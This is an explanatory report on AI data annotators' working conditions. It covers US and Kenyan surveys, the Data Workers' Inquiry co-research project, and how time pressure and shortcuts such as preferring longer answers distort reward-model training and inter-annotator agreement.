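About 110 respondents (69%) also had to meet an average estimated time, a figure for how long each type of task should take. More than half of them, or at least 35% of the whole sample, said the time was often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for this reason, and 33% did so every week. A client who sees only the finished tasks would miss these cases, although the estimate was probably furthest off for the skipped tasks.

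Only 14% of respondents said the metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing were completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. OpenAI's 19 annotators had all agreed that their instructions were clear, but an annotator may understand exactly how to compare two answers and still not know how many disagreements with a reviewer will get her suspended.

### How metrics and timers change a judgement

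The interviews help to explain how these conditions could affect the data. One person who had worked on several platforms said that rejections often came without a reason, and asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?" Annotators who aren't given a reason have to guess what was wrong. The annotator in the ibuprofen example came to prefer long answers this way.

A former Outlier worker described why appeals often fail to correct mistaken rejections. The worker, a business expert, had an answer marked down by someone who wasn't one. Instead of handling appeals properly, managers told workers that it was "a numbers game" and that they should submit more good work to raise their average. If a reviewer wrongly fails one of an annotator's 20 tasks, her score is 95%. Completing 80 more without a failure raises it to 99%. She is then safe from suspension, but her correct answer is still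 recorded as an error.

Estimated times affect decisions most directly when annotators lose money by exceeding them. A TELUS worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would get paid for five. At $14 an hour, a rate that TELUS workers reported, they would earn $1.17 for ten minutes' work, or $7 an hour. Even in ten minutes, an annotator could watch less than 6% of a three-hour video at normal speed, so they can only sample it and may miss violations. That task was moderation, but the Outlier worker described the same problem with feedback, where annotators had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and comment on it.

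Another of Outlier's rules could distort safety testing. Annotators had two hours to provoke a model into bad behaviour and were paid nothing if they failed. This gives them a reason to reuse attacks that have worked before. The client would then collect many variations on known weaknesses and learn little about new ones. Paying for serious attempts that failed would encourage annotators to try new attacks, though the client would need a way to recognise a serious attempt.

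Andrew Lauzon, a "super rater" at GlobalLogic, told the media organisation More Perfect Union that when annotators didn't know something, their instructions were to skip independent research and "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes". By his account, his employer recommended consulting a chatbot, which OpenAI's contractors lost work for doing. If Gemini gets a fact wrong and the annotator uses Gemini to check it, Google receives the error as human-approved feedback.

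Annotators can also be wrong about the answers they judge. One who worked on GlobalLogic's projects through the staffing firm Cynet reported that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that some psychiatric drugs cause. The annotator called the claim that ginkgo could control the condition "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology concluded in its 2013 guideline on the disorder that ginkgo probably helps. The model may have overstated the benefit, but marking the claim as simply false would also have been a mistake. This is the sort of question for which 87% of respondents might say they lacked training, and the example suggests that some of them did lack it.

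### Why a margin of error would mislead

Reports of opinion polls usually come with a margin of error, and it is easy to calculate one here. For a result of 87% from 160 people, it is

1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 160) ≈ 0.052,

or about five percentage points. It would be tempting to write that between 82% and 92% of US data workers get tasks they aren't trained for.

The usual margin of error doesn't apply to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey results. It measures how much a result would vary by chance from one random sample of the whole workforce to another. The two organisations had no list of the workforce to sample from, so their percentages describe only the people who responded. They estimate that the companies behind the main AI models rely on "likely tens of thousands" of data workers worldwide, but nobody has published an exact count.

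An invented example shows how far a survey's result can differ from the true share. Suppose that 690 of every 1,000 data workers sometimes get tasks they lack training for and 310 never do. People with the problem are more eager to talk about it, so 15% of them answer the survey, compared with 5% of the others. That gives about 104 responses from the first group and 16 from the second, so 87% of respondents report the problem, although the true share is 69%. With a hundred times as many responses, the margin of error would shrink to half a point, but the result would still be 18 points too high.

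The results may be biased in this direction. The survey's opening page listed supporting organisations "working to build worker power" as one of its aims, which probably attracted union supporters and put off some satisfied workers. The Alphabet Workers Union's press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), called on data workers to join the union's fight. GlobalLogic's annotators were already organising with the union, which may be why so many respondents worked there.

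But the survey could also have missed people with serious problems. Someone racing a timer for ten hours a day may not want to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire, and someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be afraid to. The six-month rule excluded anyone who had quit earlier because the deadlines were impossible. We don't know whether these gaps outweigh the extra complaints from union supporters.

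The survey is much better evidence that these practices exist. At least 56 people said the times estimated for their tasks were often too short for accurate work. Other sources support parts of what respondents said. AlgorithmWatch's interviewees independently described going unpaid when tasks at Outlier ran over the estimated time, and TechCrunch obtained the GlobalLogic guidance instructing annotators to rate answers outside their expertise.

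### Better samples and better questions

A list of workers would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem by itself. In early 2022, members of the Alphabet Workers Union emailed nearly 26,000 US vendor workers through Google's internal email for *Every Google Worker*, asking 80 questions about pay and conditions. They got 1,853 responses, or about 7%. That is more than ten times as many people as in the 2025 survey, and the response rate is known, but the people who didn't reply could have been quite different from those who did. With a list, researchers could check this by phoning 200 of the people who hadn't replied and seeing whether they gave similar answers.

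A survey of a single employer would be a manageable start, such as GlobalLogic, where The Nation reported about 1,400 raters. A random sample of 300 with a high response rate would give a more accurate picture of GlobalLogic than thousands of volunteers from across the industry, though the results couldn't be generalised to Outlier or TELUS. GlobalLogic would have to share its list of raters, and after the dismissals of union organisers there, annotators would need good assurances that the company couldn't see their answers.

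AWU-CWA and TechEquity could also make the existing data more useful by publishing the number of responses to each question, broken down by employer and kind of work. This would clear up some inconsistencies. For example, the share of independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another, and the text describes 31% as "nearly a quarter".

Even a survey with a perfect sample would only show what annotators believe about their accuracy, so someone would have to measure it to find out whether they're right. One interviewee said that TELUS already rates its workers every week on quality-control tasks. The company could give a randomly chosen half of the workers twice the estimated time for these tasks, with full pay, and compare the two groups' scores. If the extra time raised accuracy sharply on long medical answers but not on simple searches, TELUS would know which time estimates to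 change.

Outside assessors can also combine workers' accounts with evidence from management. According to SOMO, the research network Fairwork uses documents, interviews and surveys with workers, and interviews with managers. Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African operations in 2023. The company initially scored no points, according to Fairwork (2025), and then supplied additional evidence. The initial score suggests that inviting the assessment didn't guarantee a favourable result. However, Fairwork scores working conditions, and a company could treat its annotators well and still give them bad guidelines.

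### What Kenya's Data Labelers Association has collected

The Data Labelers Association is a workers' organisation in Nairobi whose members label data, moderate content and transcribe recordings. Its president, Joan Kinyua, has more than five years' experience of online data work. In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua traces the association to a workshop in August 2024, where Kenyan data workers met content moderators from Essen, Germany, who had won screen breaks and special glasses. The Kenyans launched the association in February 2025.

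The association's survey with the WageIndicator Foundation, which researches pay, is the closest Kenyan counterpart to the US study. According to WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya*, the foundation led the design and analysis, while the association reached workers through its own channels. WageIndicator published preliminary results from 57 people in *Life After Meta* (2026). The association had about 1,100 members at the time, so if all of them saw the survey, about 5% replied.

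Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. Sama was laying off more than 1,000 people during the survey, which WageIndicator acknowledges may have raised the share who were worried. WageIndicator calculated that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. This result is somewhat more credible because it does little to help a campaign against low pay, but each percentage is based on only about 30 people. The foundation also estimated that hardly any respondents earned enough to cover living and working costs.

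The preliminary results include no measure of labelling quality, though exhaustion may well cause mistakes. Other African surveys run through workers' groups have also focused on working conditions. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in a local collective's messaging channel, using ten questions on subjects such as hours, pay and graphic content. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) drew on 81 responses to a questionnaire run with a content moderators' union. These numbers can't simply be added together, because workers may belong to several groups and have answered more than one survey.

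Some workers may also be tired of dealing with researchers. ISOC Live's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026) announces the association's new guidelines for researchers and journalists, which it wrote because taking part in studies and media investigations had repeatedly harmed data workers. Workers who were harmed this way are probably less likely to answer another survey.

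### Instructions that don't fit the place

Kinyua's testimony is more informative about quality than the survey. In a written interview with Karen in *AISW #105*, she described a language-model project in Kiswahili. She asked the model a question, read its responses and chose the one that fitted best, which is close to a preference comparison. Some responses were ambiguous, irrelevant or too general, so she had to rely heavily on her own knowledge of the language and context.

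The interviewer then asked whether any questions had contained assumptions that made every answer wrong for a Kenyan user. Kinyua chose to reply "in a general way", saying that instructions sometimes included assumptions that didn't fit local reality and that data workers had to follow them strictly anyway. Her example was photos and videos of protests, which a task could frame as signs that a country is unsafe. Kenyans might see the same protests as a response to real injustice.

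Kinyua's example is weaker evidence than an account of one particular item would be. The question she was asked suggested the answer, and she didn't say which client had written the instructions or how often this happened. The example also concerns images rather than the Kiswahili project. But she did this work herself, and the problem she describes is easy to reconstruct.

Suppose a client asks annotators to label street videos as "safe" or "unsafe", and its guidelines say that any large protest is unsafe. A Kenyan annotator sees a peaceful march through Nairobi and knows that the shops along the route are open, but under the guidelines she has to choose "unsafe". Her colleagues have to do the same, so the client records perfect agreement. A chatbot later trained on these labels may warn travellers away from a city where daily life is continuing as normal.

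The client may have good reason to want such a label. A justified march can still be dangerous for a passer-by, and a company that plans delivery routes may want to avoid every large crowd. The error comes from using one word for several things. Separate questions about crowd size, any violence and the reason for the protest would let annotators record what they know without deciding whether Kenya is safe.

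Hiring local annotators solves only part of the problem. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, three nationals of each country labelled that country's comments. The Kenyan team's languages included Kiswahili, Kikuyu, Luo and Sheng, a Nairobi slang. Local annotators like these would catch meanings that an outsider misses, although three people can't represent the range of opinion in a country. But Kinyua was also a local annotator, and she said the instructions stopped her from using what she knew.

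A client could measure both effects by showing the same 100 protest videos to three groups. Suppose Kenyans who follow the guidelines call 80 unsafe, Kenyans who use their own judgement call 45 unsafe, and foreigners who use their own judgement call 70 unsafe. Local knowledge then changes the verdict on at least 25 videos, but the client doesn't benefit from it while annotators have to follow the guidelines.

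Kinyua (2026), in *Human Capital*, proposes the simpler remedy of telling annotators whom they work for and what the technology is supposed to do. "I might have better feedback", she says, if the two sides could discuss it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed a US worker who had labelled satellite images without knowing their purpose and wanted to be sure it wasn't something horrible. Clients have a reason to keep quiet, because some annotators might refuse a project once they knew its purpose, or slant their answers to suit it. But a client could stay anonymous and still explain that the protest labels were for planning delivery routes, which would give annotators a much better idea of what "unsafe" meant.

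## The Data Workers' Inquiry: annotators as paid researchers

The organisers of the Data Workers' Inquiry, an international project that began in 2023, pay data workers as researchers. The workers choose their own questions, interview their colleagues and publish what they find, whereas data workers in the US and Kenyan surveys mostly answered questions that other people had written. Kinyua's *Organizing Across Borders* is one of the Inquiry's results.

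### From Marx's questionnaire to co-research

In April 1880 Karl Marx, in *A Workers' Inquiry*, put a hundred questions to French workers, on subjects ranging from workshop lighting to strikes. He believed that "they alone can describe with full knowledge" what they suffered. Some of his questions were leading. One asks workers on piece rates whether the quality of the goods isn't a pretext for wrongful deductions from their wages. Annotators who have lost pay over rejected work would recognise the complaint.

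Haider and Mohandesi wrote in Viewpoint Magazine's *Workers' Inquiry* (2013) that Marx died without receiving a single reply to his questionnaire. Notes from Below's *Karl Marx's Workers' Inquiry* reports on a later archive search by its editor, which found workers' replies to Dutch and Polish versions but none to the 25,000 French copies. In 1886 a Polish socialist paper went further than Marx by telling readers who had no printed questionnaire to write their own.

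Later inquiries dropped the questionnaire. In *The American Worker*, a 1947 pamphlet, a US car worker described his factory in his own words. He could raise subjects that no one had thought to ask about, but Woodcock (2014) points out in *The Workers' Inquiry from Trotskyism to Operaismo* that the pamphlet presented one man's experience as that of all factory workers. In Italy in the early 1960s, left-wing researchers around the journal *Quaderni Rossi* studied firms such as Fiat and Olivetti. The philosopher Toni Negri, who worked with them in the north-east, recalls in *Toni Negri* that they called their approach co-research because they studied how work was organised inside the factory together with the workers.

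The Data Workers' Inquiry draws on both this history and participatory action research, a tradition with deep roots in Latin America. In this kind of research, academics and the people affected by a problem study it together in order to change it. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) explains how the project adapts both traditions to data work.

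Milagros Miceli, who leads the project, had spent years interviewing data workers, including in Sofia and Buenos Aires. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she writes that she built a career on their stories while their conditions stayed the same. In mid-2023 she began planning a project in which the workers themselves would do the research. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the Technical University of Berlin run it together and published the first works in July 2024.

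### The four phases

The organisers divide an inquiry into four phases, which overlap in practice. During recruitment, they look for people who do data work for a platform or an outsourcing company and have some experience organising colleagues. They interview candidates, discuss the risks and go through the contracts, which are available in several languages.

Those who join become "community researchers". The organisers offered them 35 euros an hour, about what an entry-level researcher earns at a German academic institution, for 50 to 70 hours of work, a total of 1,750 to 2,450 euros each. The work was to take two to three months, though Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* gives two to four. Without pay, only people who could afford to work unpaid would take part. But someone who earns far less from annotation may hesitate to disagree with the organisers paying this rate, just as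 annotators may hesitate to criticise a developer.

The second phase covers training and design. Community researchers attend group sessions on research methods and data handling, and each has an adviser from the organising team who shares a language with them and ideally knows their subject. The researchers also manage a budget, which they can use to pay interviewees and illustrators and to cover travel.

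The organisers first offered the community researchers a shortened version of Marx's questionnaire. Salim Wagner's *Rethinking the Inquiry* (2025) explains that the team removed the questions about oil lamps and furnaces, added some about mental health and management by algorithm, and ended up with 20 open questions. Community researchers didn't find them helpful. One saw no point in asking colleagues about their salaries, because everyone earned roughly the same. An outsider would have needed to ask, and might have spent part of every interview on it. In later inquiries, the organisers presented the 20 questions only as a starting point.

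In the production phase, community researchers analyse their interviews, choose a format, such as a report, a comic or a film, and decide how much of their own identity to reveal. Local lawyers check each work before publication, and the team disguises names, faces and voices where necessary. After one inquiry distressed its author, the organisers brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other researchers, which Miceli wishes they had done earlier.

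The last phase is publication and action. The authors own their works and release them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, so journalists can quote a finished work without asking its author to repeat a painful story or risk exposure again. The organisers also help the authors present their demands to politicians and continue organising.

Confidentiality affects all four phases. In *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, Miceli told Dachwitz that some data workers had avoided seeking legal or psychological help because they believed it would break their non-disclosure agreements. According to Salim Wagner, nearly a third of the community researchers stayed anonymous.

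### Nineteen people or twenty-five

Different accounts of the project give different totals.

| Account | Data workers doing research | Works | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli's history, May 2025 | No total given | 16, with eight more planned | 6 |
| Methods paper, 2025 | 25 | 21 | 10 |
| Project home page, August 2026 | 19 | 24 on the list | 9 |

The number of works probably rose because the project kept publishing. There are fewer works than researchers because some groups produced one together. The figure of 19 on the home page of the Data Workers' Inquiry is harder to reconcile with the other figures. The list below it credits more than 19 people and includes works from Spain and Britain, which the accompanying sentence about countries omits. That sentence probably dates from an earlier stage of the project. The methods paper's figures of 25 people and 21 works are the better ones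 to quote for 2023 to 2025. None of these totals includes the colleagues whom the community researchers interviewed.

### A podcast, a zine and an animated film

Miceli and her co-authors describe three inquiries in detail. In the first, three content moderators studied their own workplace at Telus Digital in Germany, where they screened posts on Facebook and Instagram. They already had a works council when they joined the inquiry. They adapted Marx's questionnaire by adding questions about work-life balance and the professional standing of moderators, then used it to interview colleagues for a podcast. Other participants had found the organisers' version of the questions unhelpful, so it may matter who adapts the questionnaire.

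The three had signed strict non-disclosure agreements but decided to name Telus and Meta. They used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted, and recorded in German because their accents in English might have identified them. Miceli told Dachwitz that a Telus moderator in Essen had suffered retaliation after testifying in the German parliament the year before. Because of these disguises, listeners must rely on the organisers' word that the speakers are moderators.

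The moderators belonged to the trade union ver.di, but membership gave them no legal protection, and they criticised this in the podcast. They later turned their demands into a letter to members of the European Parliament, and Miceli read it aloud at a hearing.

Botlhokwa Ranta, who had moderated content for Meta at Sama in Nairobi, led the second inquiry. She joined with three colleagues, but they had different interests and some conflicts, so they worked separately. Ranta interviewed migrant women about gender-based violence at work and depending on an employer for a visa. As a migrant and a former colleague, she could probably hear accounts that the women would not have given to a visiting academic.

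Ranta gathered many interviews but struggled to turn them into a single story. The organisers helped her structure it and, with her agreement, hired a copyeditor. She rejected the first illustrators' samples and chose a designer in Brazil and an illustrator in Germany. The result was a zine, a small self-published magazine. Revisiting the women's accounts of sexual violence distressed her, so the organisers found a therapist. During the research she also learned that former Sama workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. She and the organisers helped set up a fund that paid for passports and tickets home for 11 women.

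The third inquiry is by Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, the Venezuelan in Colombia whom AFP interviewed about her work on five platforms. She was the only member of her Facebook and WhatsApp groups to join the project, but she consulted the others throughout and wrote the script for an animated film with them. The film deals with irregular hours, low wages, uncertainty and unpaid time, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Spotlight* (2024). She used her own name, but the group decided not to identify the platforms or their clients, which protected people who still depended on those platforms. As a result, nobody can compare the film with a particular platform's rules or payment records. Fuentes Anaya later testified at the European Parliament, drawing on a statement she had written with her peers.

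### How much of the project concerns labels

The podcast and the zine are about content moderation, and the film is about conditions on platforms in general. They are fairly typical of the project. Judging by the titles and summaries on its home page, about ten of the 24 works deal mainly with moderation. There is no mention of comparing or scoring chatbot answers in the summaries, although the works themselves may touch on it. Two works deal with people who pretended to be chatbots, which is closer to chatbot development than moderation is but still isn't rating answers.

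Three of the 24 seem closely related to whether labels are correct. Roukaya al-Hammada's report and Yasser Alrayes's film are about data annotation. A Brazilian worker who uses the name Ruba made an animated video about strict time and quality checks and opaque rules. The report and the film are the most useful starting points for a developer that wants to know why its annotators make mistakes.

### Paying for gaps in the guidelines

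For *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks*, Al Hammada (2024) interviewed the team of ten annotators she leads in Lebanon. Most of them have no other way to use their degrees, because the country restricts Syrian refugees to farming, construction and cleaning. They work for Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise that trains people affected by conflict and finds them paid projects.

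The team usually cleans sets of images by removing the ones a client doesn't want. One annotator earned 140 euros for 10,000 images and said such a project takes 7 to 14 days at 4 to 7 hours a day, or 28 to 98 hours. That is roughly 1.40 to 5 euros an hour and 10 to 35 seconds per image. The annotator said the job looks like "a click of a button" but demands close attention.

The annotators must be at least 97% accurate. If they fall short, they correct the work without pay. Al Hammada reports that the guidelines often don't cover all the cases in a dataset. Annotators can't contact the client, so they take the unusual cases to Humans in the Loop, which passes them on. Even after Humans in the Loop has checked the finished work against the instructions, a client is sometimes dissatisfied and sends new clarifications. The team then has to redo the job for the same fee.

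An invented case shows how a gap in the guidelines can turn into an annotator's error. A client wants pictures of cars and tells the team to remove blurred ones, but says nothing about toy cars. The 10,000 images include 400 sharp pictures of toys. The annotators keep them, which is a fair reading of the instructions, but the client wanted them removed. Accuracy is therefore at most 96%, and the work fails. To find the toys, the annotators have to look through all the images they kept, so the correction takes nearly as long as the original job. If they look at all 10,000 again, they have made 20,000 judgements for 140 euros, or 0.7 cents each. The client gets a corrected dataset at no extra cost and has little financial reason to write better guidelines.

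Al Hammada supervised the people she interviewed. She writes that she assigns daily tasks, cannot tolerate excuses during a project and may seem strict. The report contains complaints about pay, clients and guidelines but none about team leaders. The team may have had none, or may not have wanted to tell her. She also represents the team on her employer's advisory board, according to Humans in the Loop's *Beneficiary Testimonials*. She took a risk by criticising unpaid repeat work, because she depends on Humans in the Loop for further projects.

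*Annotate to Educate* (Alrayes, 2024) is about the training annotators receive. Alrayes, who studied computer engineering in Damascus, compares annotators with programmers, who learn from mistakes on one project and avoid them on the next. Annotators also make mistakes until they work out what their training left out, but the next client has different rules. By the time they understand a project, it is often over. Alrayes's colleague Moaiad expected to work five hours a day but spent another five correcting errors from the first five.

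Clients lose out too, because the annotators finish a project knowing which rules were missing and then move on. A client could pay them for one more hour to write those rules down, then use the rules to train the next team.

*From Energy Crises to Earnings Cuts*, a separate article by Alrayes, describes long, repetitive training videos and complicated documents in foreign languages. Annotators fill the gaps by guessing. When a client rejects a batch, the whole team loses pay, often without learning the reason. Applicants also complete unpaid test tasks that form part of the project's dataset. Alrayes doesn't say whether clients keep the answers of applicants who fail the test. If they do, some of their data comes from people they considered unfit for the job.

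### Three kinds of claim

The project treats workers as the "epistemic authority" on their own exploitation, meaning others should defer to the workers' knowledge of it. Miceli has interviewed about 100 data workers, but she told Dachwitz that she would never know how it feels to depend on this work.

The workers' authority is strongest on working conditions. Al Hammada's team knows what it earned and how often it repeated a job, and Ranta knows first-hand what depending on a work visa was like. Second-hand details can still vary between accounts. Alrayes gives two accounts of what happened to a colleague called Hind. In the text that accompanies his film, changes to her pay left her with "minimal profits"; in his article, she received less than she had spent on electricity and internet. The two versions may refer to different projects, but a payslip and her receipts would settle the question,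 and asking for them would not insult her.

Nor can Al Hammada's report on a team of ten show how common its problems are elsewhere.

When a task goes wrong, annotators know part of what happened and the client knows the rest. The annotators in the invented example know that the guidelines don't mention toy cars, that they guessed, and which way they guessed. But whether a toy belongs in the dataset depends on what the client is building, so the annotators can only report that the question came up. Annotators can also be mistaken about the subject matter, as the US annotator was about ginkgo. When a study uses their accounts, it helps to record "the guidelines gave no answer" as an observation and "the label was wrong" as a claim that someone still has to check.

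Annotators are in a poor position to judge how their working conditions affect models. Miceli writes that the works by Alrayes and Ruba "showed the link" between exploitative conditions, poor training and the quality of AI training data. Alrayes's account supports part of this claim, since poorly trained annotators did make mistakes, but they then spent hours of their free time correcting them. If the corrections were good, the client received accurate labels despite the bad conditions. Alrayes would have needed the delivered labels to show that the data was poor, and the model's results as well to show any effect on the model, but he had neither.

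The same limit applies to questions about purpose. In *'I hope this isn't for weapons'*, Miceli (2024) recalls meeting Fatma, a young Syrian in Sofia who was outlining cars, people and buildings in satellite images. Fatma thought the architecture looked familiar and hoped the images weren't for weapons. Her manager said they were for automatic piloting of aircraft. Miceli checked the client's website, which confirmed this but also listed drones and surveillance among the uses. Miceli might not have recognised the architecture, and Fatma had probably never seen the website, but neither could find out what the client did with Fatma's labels.

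### Organised workers and political organisers

The project only recruits people who are already involved in organising, and they may well be more critical of their employers than less active colleagues are. Miceli and her co-authors defend the rule as a safety measure, because people with experience and contacts are better able to handle the risks of speaking out. This is a good reason, but the participants are still not typical. Their interviews help somewhat, since the colleagues they talk to need not be involved in organising. An inquiry could also report how many of its interviewees belonged to a union or a similar group, so that readers could see whether the others described the same problems.

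The organisers describe the project as Marxist, want research to support workers' struggles and reject the idea that research can be neutral. But one community researcher openly supported neoliberal economic policies and criticised socialism. Miceli and colleagues write that this made them ask whether they were assuming that workers share their views, and whether the method should make room for those who don't. They leave both questions open. They deserve credit for reporting the episode, but they don't say what that person's inquiry found or whether the disagreement affected it.

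An organiser's politics matters more for some findings than for others. An organiser who opposes capitalism and one who supports it would both have to accept that the fee was 1.4 cents an image, but they could easily disagree about whether the job is exploitation or a rare opportunity. Al Hammada's report contains both views. She remembers her first paid project as a return to life, and later describes unpaid work that she and her colleagues could not refuse. An organiser with a strong view either way might be tempted to encourage her to write only about the experience that supports it.

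Participants also disagreed about what they had in common. Some moderators in Kenya considered themselves tech workers, while moderators in Germany insisted they were data workers because their decisions help train AI. A group of platform labellers set themselves apart from moderators, who they thought had better protection at work. The organisers regard such differences as an obstacle to solidarity.

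### Whose words, and whose decisions

A community researcher who has never written a report may need help, and that help can change what she says. In Viewpoint Magazine's *Organic Composition of Capital and Labor Power at Olivetti (1961)* (2013), Alquati, who studied Olivetti for *Quaderni Rossi*, complains of "editorial cuts and dismemberments" to his own inquiry and writes that such practices contributed to the group's split in 1963.

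Miceli admits to the same difficulty. She wanted the works to reach a broad audience without losing their rawness, and writes that every suggested edit felt "like a small betrayal". But according to Salim Wagner, some of the first participants wanted direction and were frustrated when the organisers insisted that they decide everything themselves. So in later inquiries the team proposed interview questions once someone had chosen a topic, and guided the writing more closely.

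That probably improved the works, but it makes the source of a finding harder to trace. If three annotators in different countries all complain about management by algorithm, they may have noticed the same problem independently, or their advisers may have suggested the same question. Miceli and colleagues say their method cannot resolve the tension between support and independence. A short note with each work could at least show who proposed the questions and what the editors changed. For anonymous works, the note would have to leave out anything that could identify the author.

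Critics also warn of participation washing, in which an organisation invites the people affected, publicises their presence and makes the decisions without them. The project replies that its participants receive a researcher's wage, control a budget and own the results. There is some evidence that they also make important decisions. The German moderators chose to name companies that could have taken action against them. Ranta turned down the first illustrators. Community researchers asked the organisers to put events and meetings with policymakers ahead of academic articles, and the organisers agreed.

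The methods paper is a less clear case. One of its seven authors, Krystal Kauffman, is a data worker who also organises with Turkopticon. The 25 community researchers appear in the acknowledgements, which describe their role in shaping the method as decisive. Many of them may not have wanted to spend unpaid weeks on an academic paper, and some needed to stay anonymous. But academic credit for the method goes mainly to the organisers, who say they have also had to explain their own contribution to sceptics.

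Al Hammada's employer, Humans in the Loop, also gives annotators a say through an advisory board. She sits on the board, yet her report describes teams repeating whole projects for nothing. The board may have raised this and lost, or it may never have discussed it. A company could show that its board has influence by publishing what the annotators proposed and how it responded. A developer that adopted paid annotator research to improve its guidelines could do the same, because it could pay well and hold the workshops without changing the guidelines.

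## Whether working conditions show up in the feedback data

Annotators describe short task times, strict accuracy targets and poor training, but they can't see the effect on the finished model. That effect depends partly on what annotators do when they can't judge an item properly. Some click at random, while others use a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, which does much more damage to a reward model.

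### What a reward model learns from guesses

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two answers' reward scores into the chance that an annotator prefers one of them:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance that an annotator chooses one answer over another is the logistic function of the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73% and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula roughly matches how often annotators chose each answer.

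Suppose that 80% of annotators with enough time to check would prefer the better of two answers. The matching score gap is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39. Now suppose that 30% of the judgements come from people who ran out of time and clicked at random. Half of those clicks land on the better answer by luck, so its observed share is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%.

The score gap falls to 0.90. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but the preference looks weaker than it is.

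Random clicks pull the share towards 50% but never past it, so a client can compensate by buying more judgements. Random clicks do more harm when they cluster on one kind of question. If annotators judge jokes carefully but guess on 60% of medical comparisons, the gap stays at 1.39 for jokes but falls to 0.49 for medicine. Further training would then probably improve the chatbot's jokes more than its medical advice.

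### Why more data doesn't cure a shortcut

In the ibuprofen example, the short answer was right and the long one was dangerous. Suppose again that careful annotators would choose the right answer 80% of the time, but that 40% of the judgements favour whichever text is longer. The short answer then gets 80% of the remaining 60%, or 48% of all judgements. The score gap becomes −0.08, and the reward model ranks the dangerous answer slightly higher.

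The table shows how likely the majority is to favour the right answer as the client collects more judgements on this one comparison.

| Judgements | All careful | 30% random | 40% choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 85% | 46% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10% |

A larger sample reveals the real preference despite random clicks, but with the shortcut it makes the wrong result look more certain, because the share settles at 48% however many people the client asks. To correct this, the client needs different data, such as judgements from people with time to check, or pairs of answers of equal length.

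The error also spreads to new questions. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs. Careful annotators would choose the longer answer half the time. Annotators who take the shortcut choose it 52% of the time when it is worse and 88% of the time when it is better, which averages 70%. Length now looks like a sign of quality, so further training will reward the chatbot for padding its answers.

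### Agreement as a flawed measure of quality

A client that tracks inter-annotator agreement might not notice the shortcut. Two careful annotators agree on the ibuprofen comparison 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). When 40% of judgements follow the shortcut, agreement falls to 50%, which might prompt someone to investigate. But once more than 75% follow it, agreement rises above 68%, and it reaches 100% when everyone picks the longer answer. On a toss-up, where careful annotators would split evenly, any shared shortcut raises agreement. If 40% of judgements follow it, agreement rises from 50% to 58%.

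Agreement measures whether different people give the same answer, not whether the answer is right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call the first reliability and the second validity, terms from the social sciences. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, they reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of the interviewees who had managed annotation calculated agreement and tried to get it high, although several acknowledged that high agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct. They felt they needed the figure for other people to accept their data.

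One interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where lawyers and witnesses often interrupt one another. The team struggled to decide whether to count an exchange once or three times. They chose to label longer passages, expecting this to raise agreement, but the measurement became less informative. A passage that repeated a claim about a woman five times now counted once, and the interviewee thought the repetition mattered to listeners.

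Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad annotations. The examples here are invented.

| Source | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator clicks on A but meant B | Feedback or retraining |
| Ambiguity | The guidelines don't define "more accurate" | Clearer guidelines |
| Impossibility | The user asks about "my tablets" without naming them | More context, or dropping the item |
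| Subjectivity | Two annotators value a blunt tone differently | Clearer guidelines on whose taste counts |
| Identity | A chatbot made the choice, but the client wanted a human's | Better screening of annotators |

All five can produce low agreement, so the client can't tell from the score alone what to change. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated low-agreement work as error and refused to pay many annotators. If the question was ambiguous, withholding pay would punish them for the client's mistake and leave the question ambiguous.

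Asking an annotator the same question twice helps separate stable differences of opinion from random error, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues report that a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology found only 56 that measured whether annotators agreed with themselves.

### The same annotator, different scores

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) checks two research datasets for such changes of mind. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful users' requests were, from 0 to 100. The team compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. An appendix gives 55% for PRISM, based on about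 44,000 pairs at the same similarity cut-off, so the team evidently selected pairs differently for the two counts.

Some of the changes are large. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

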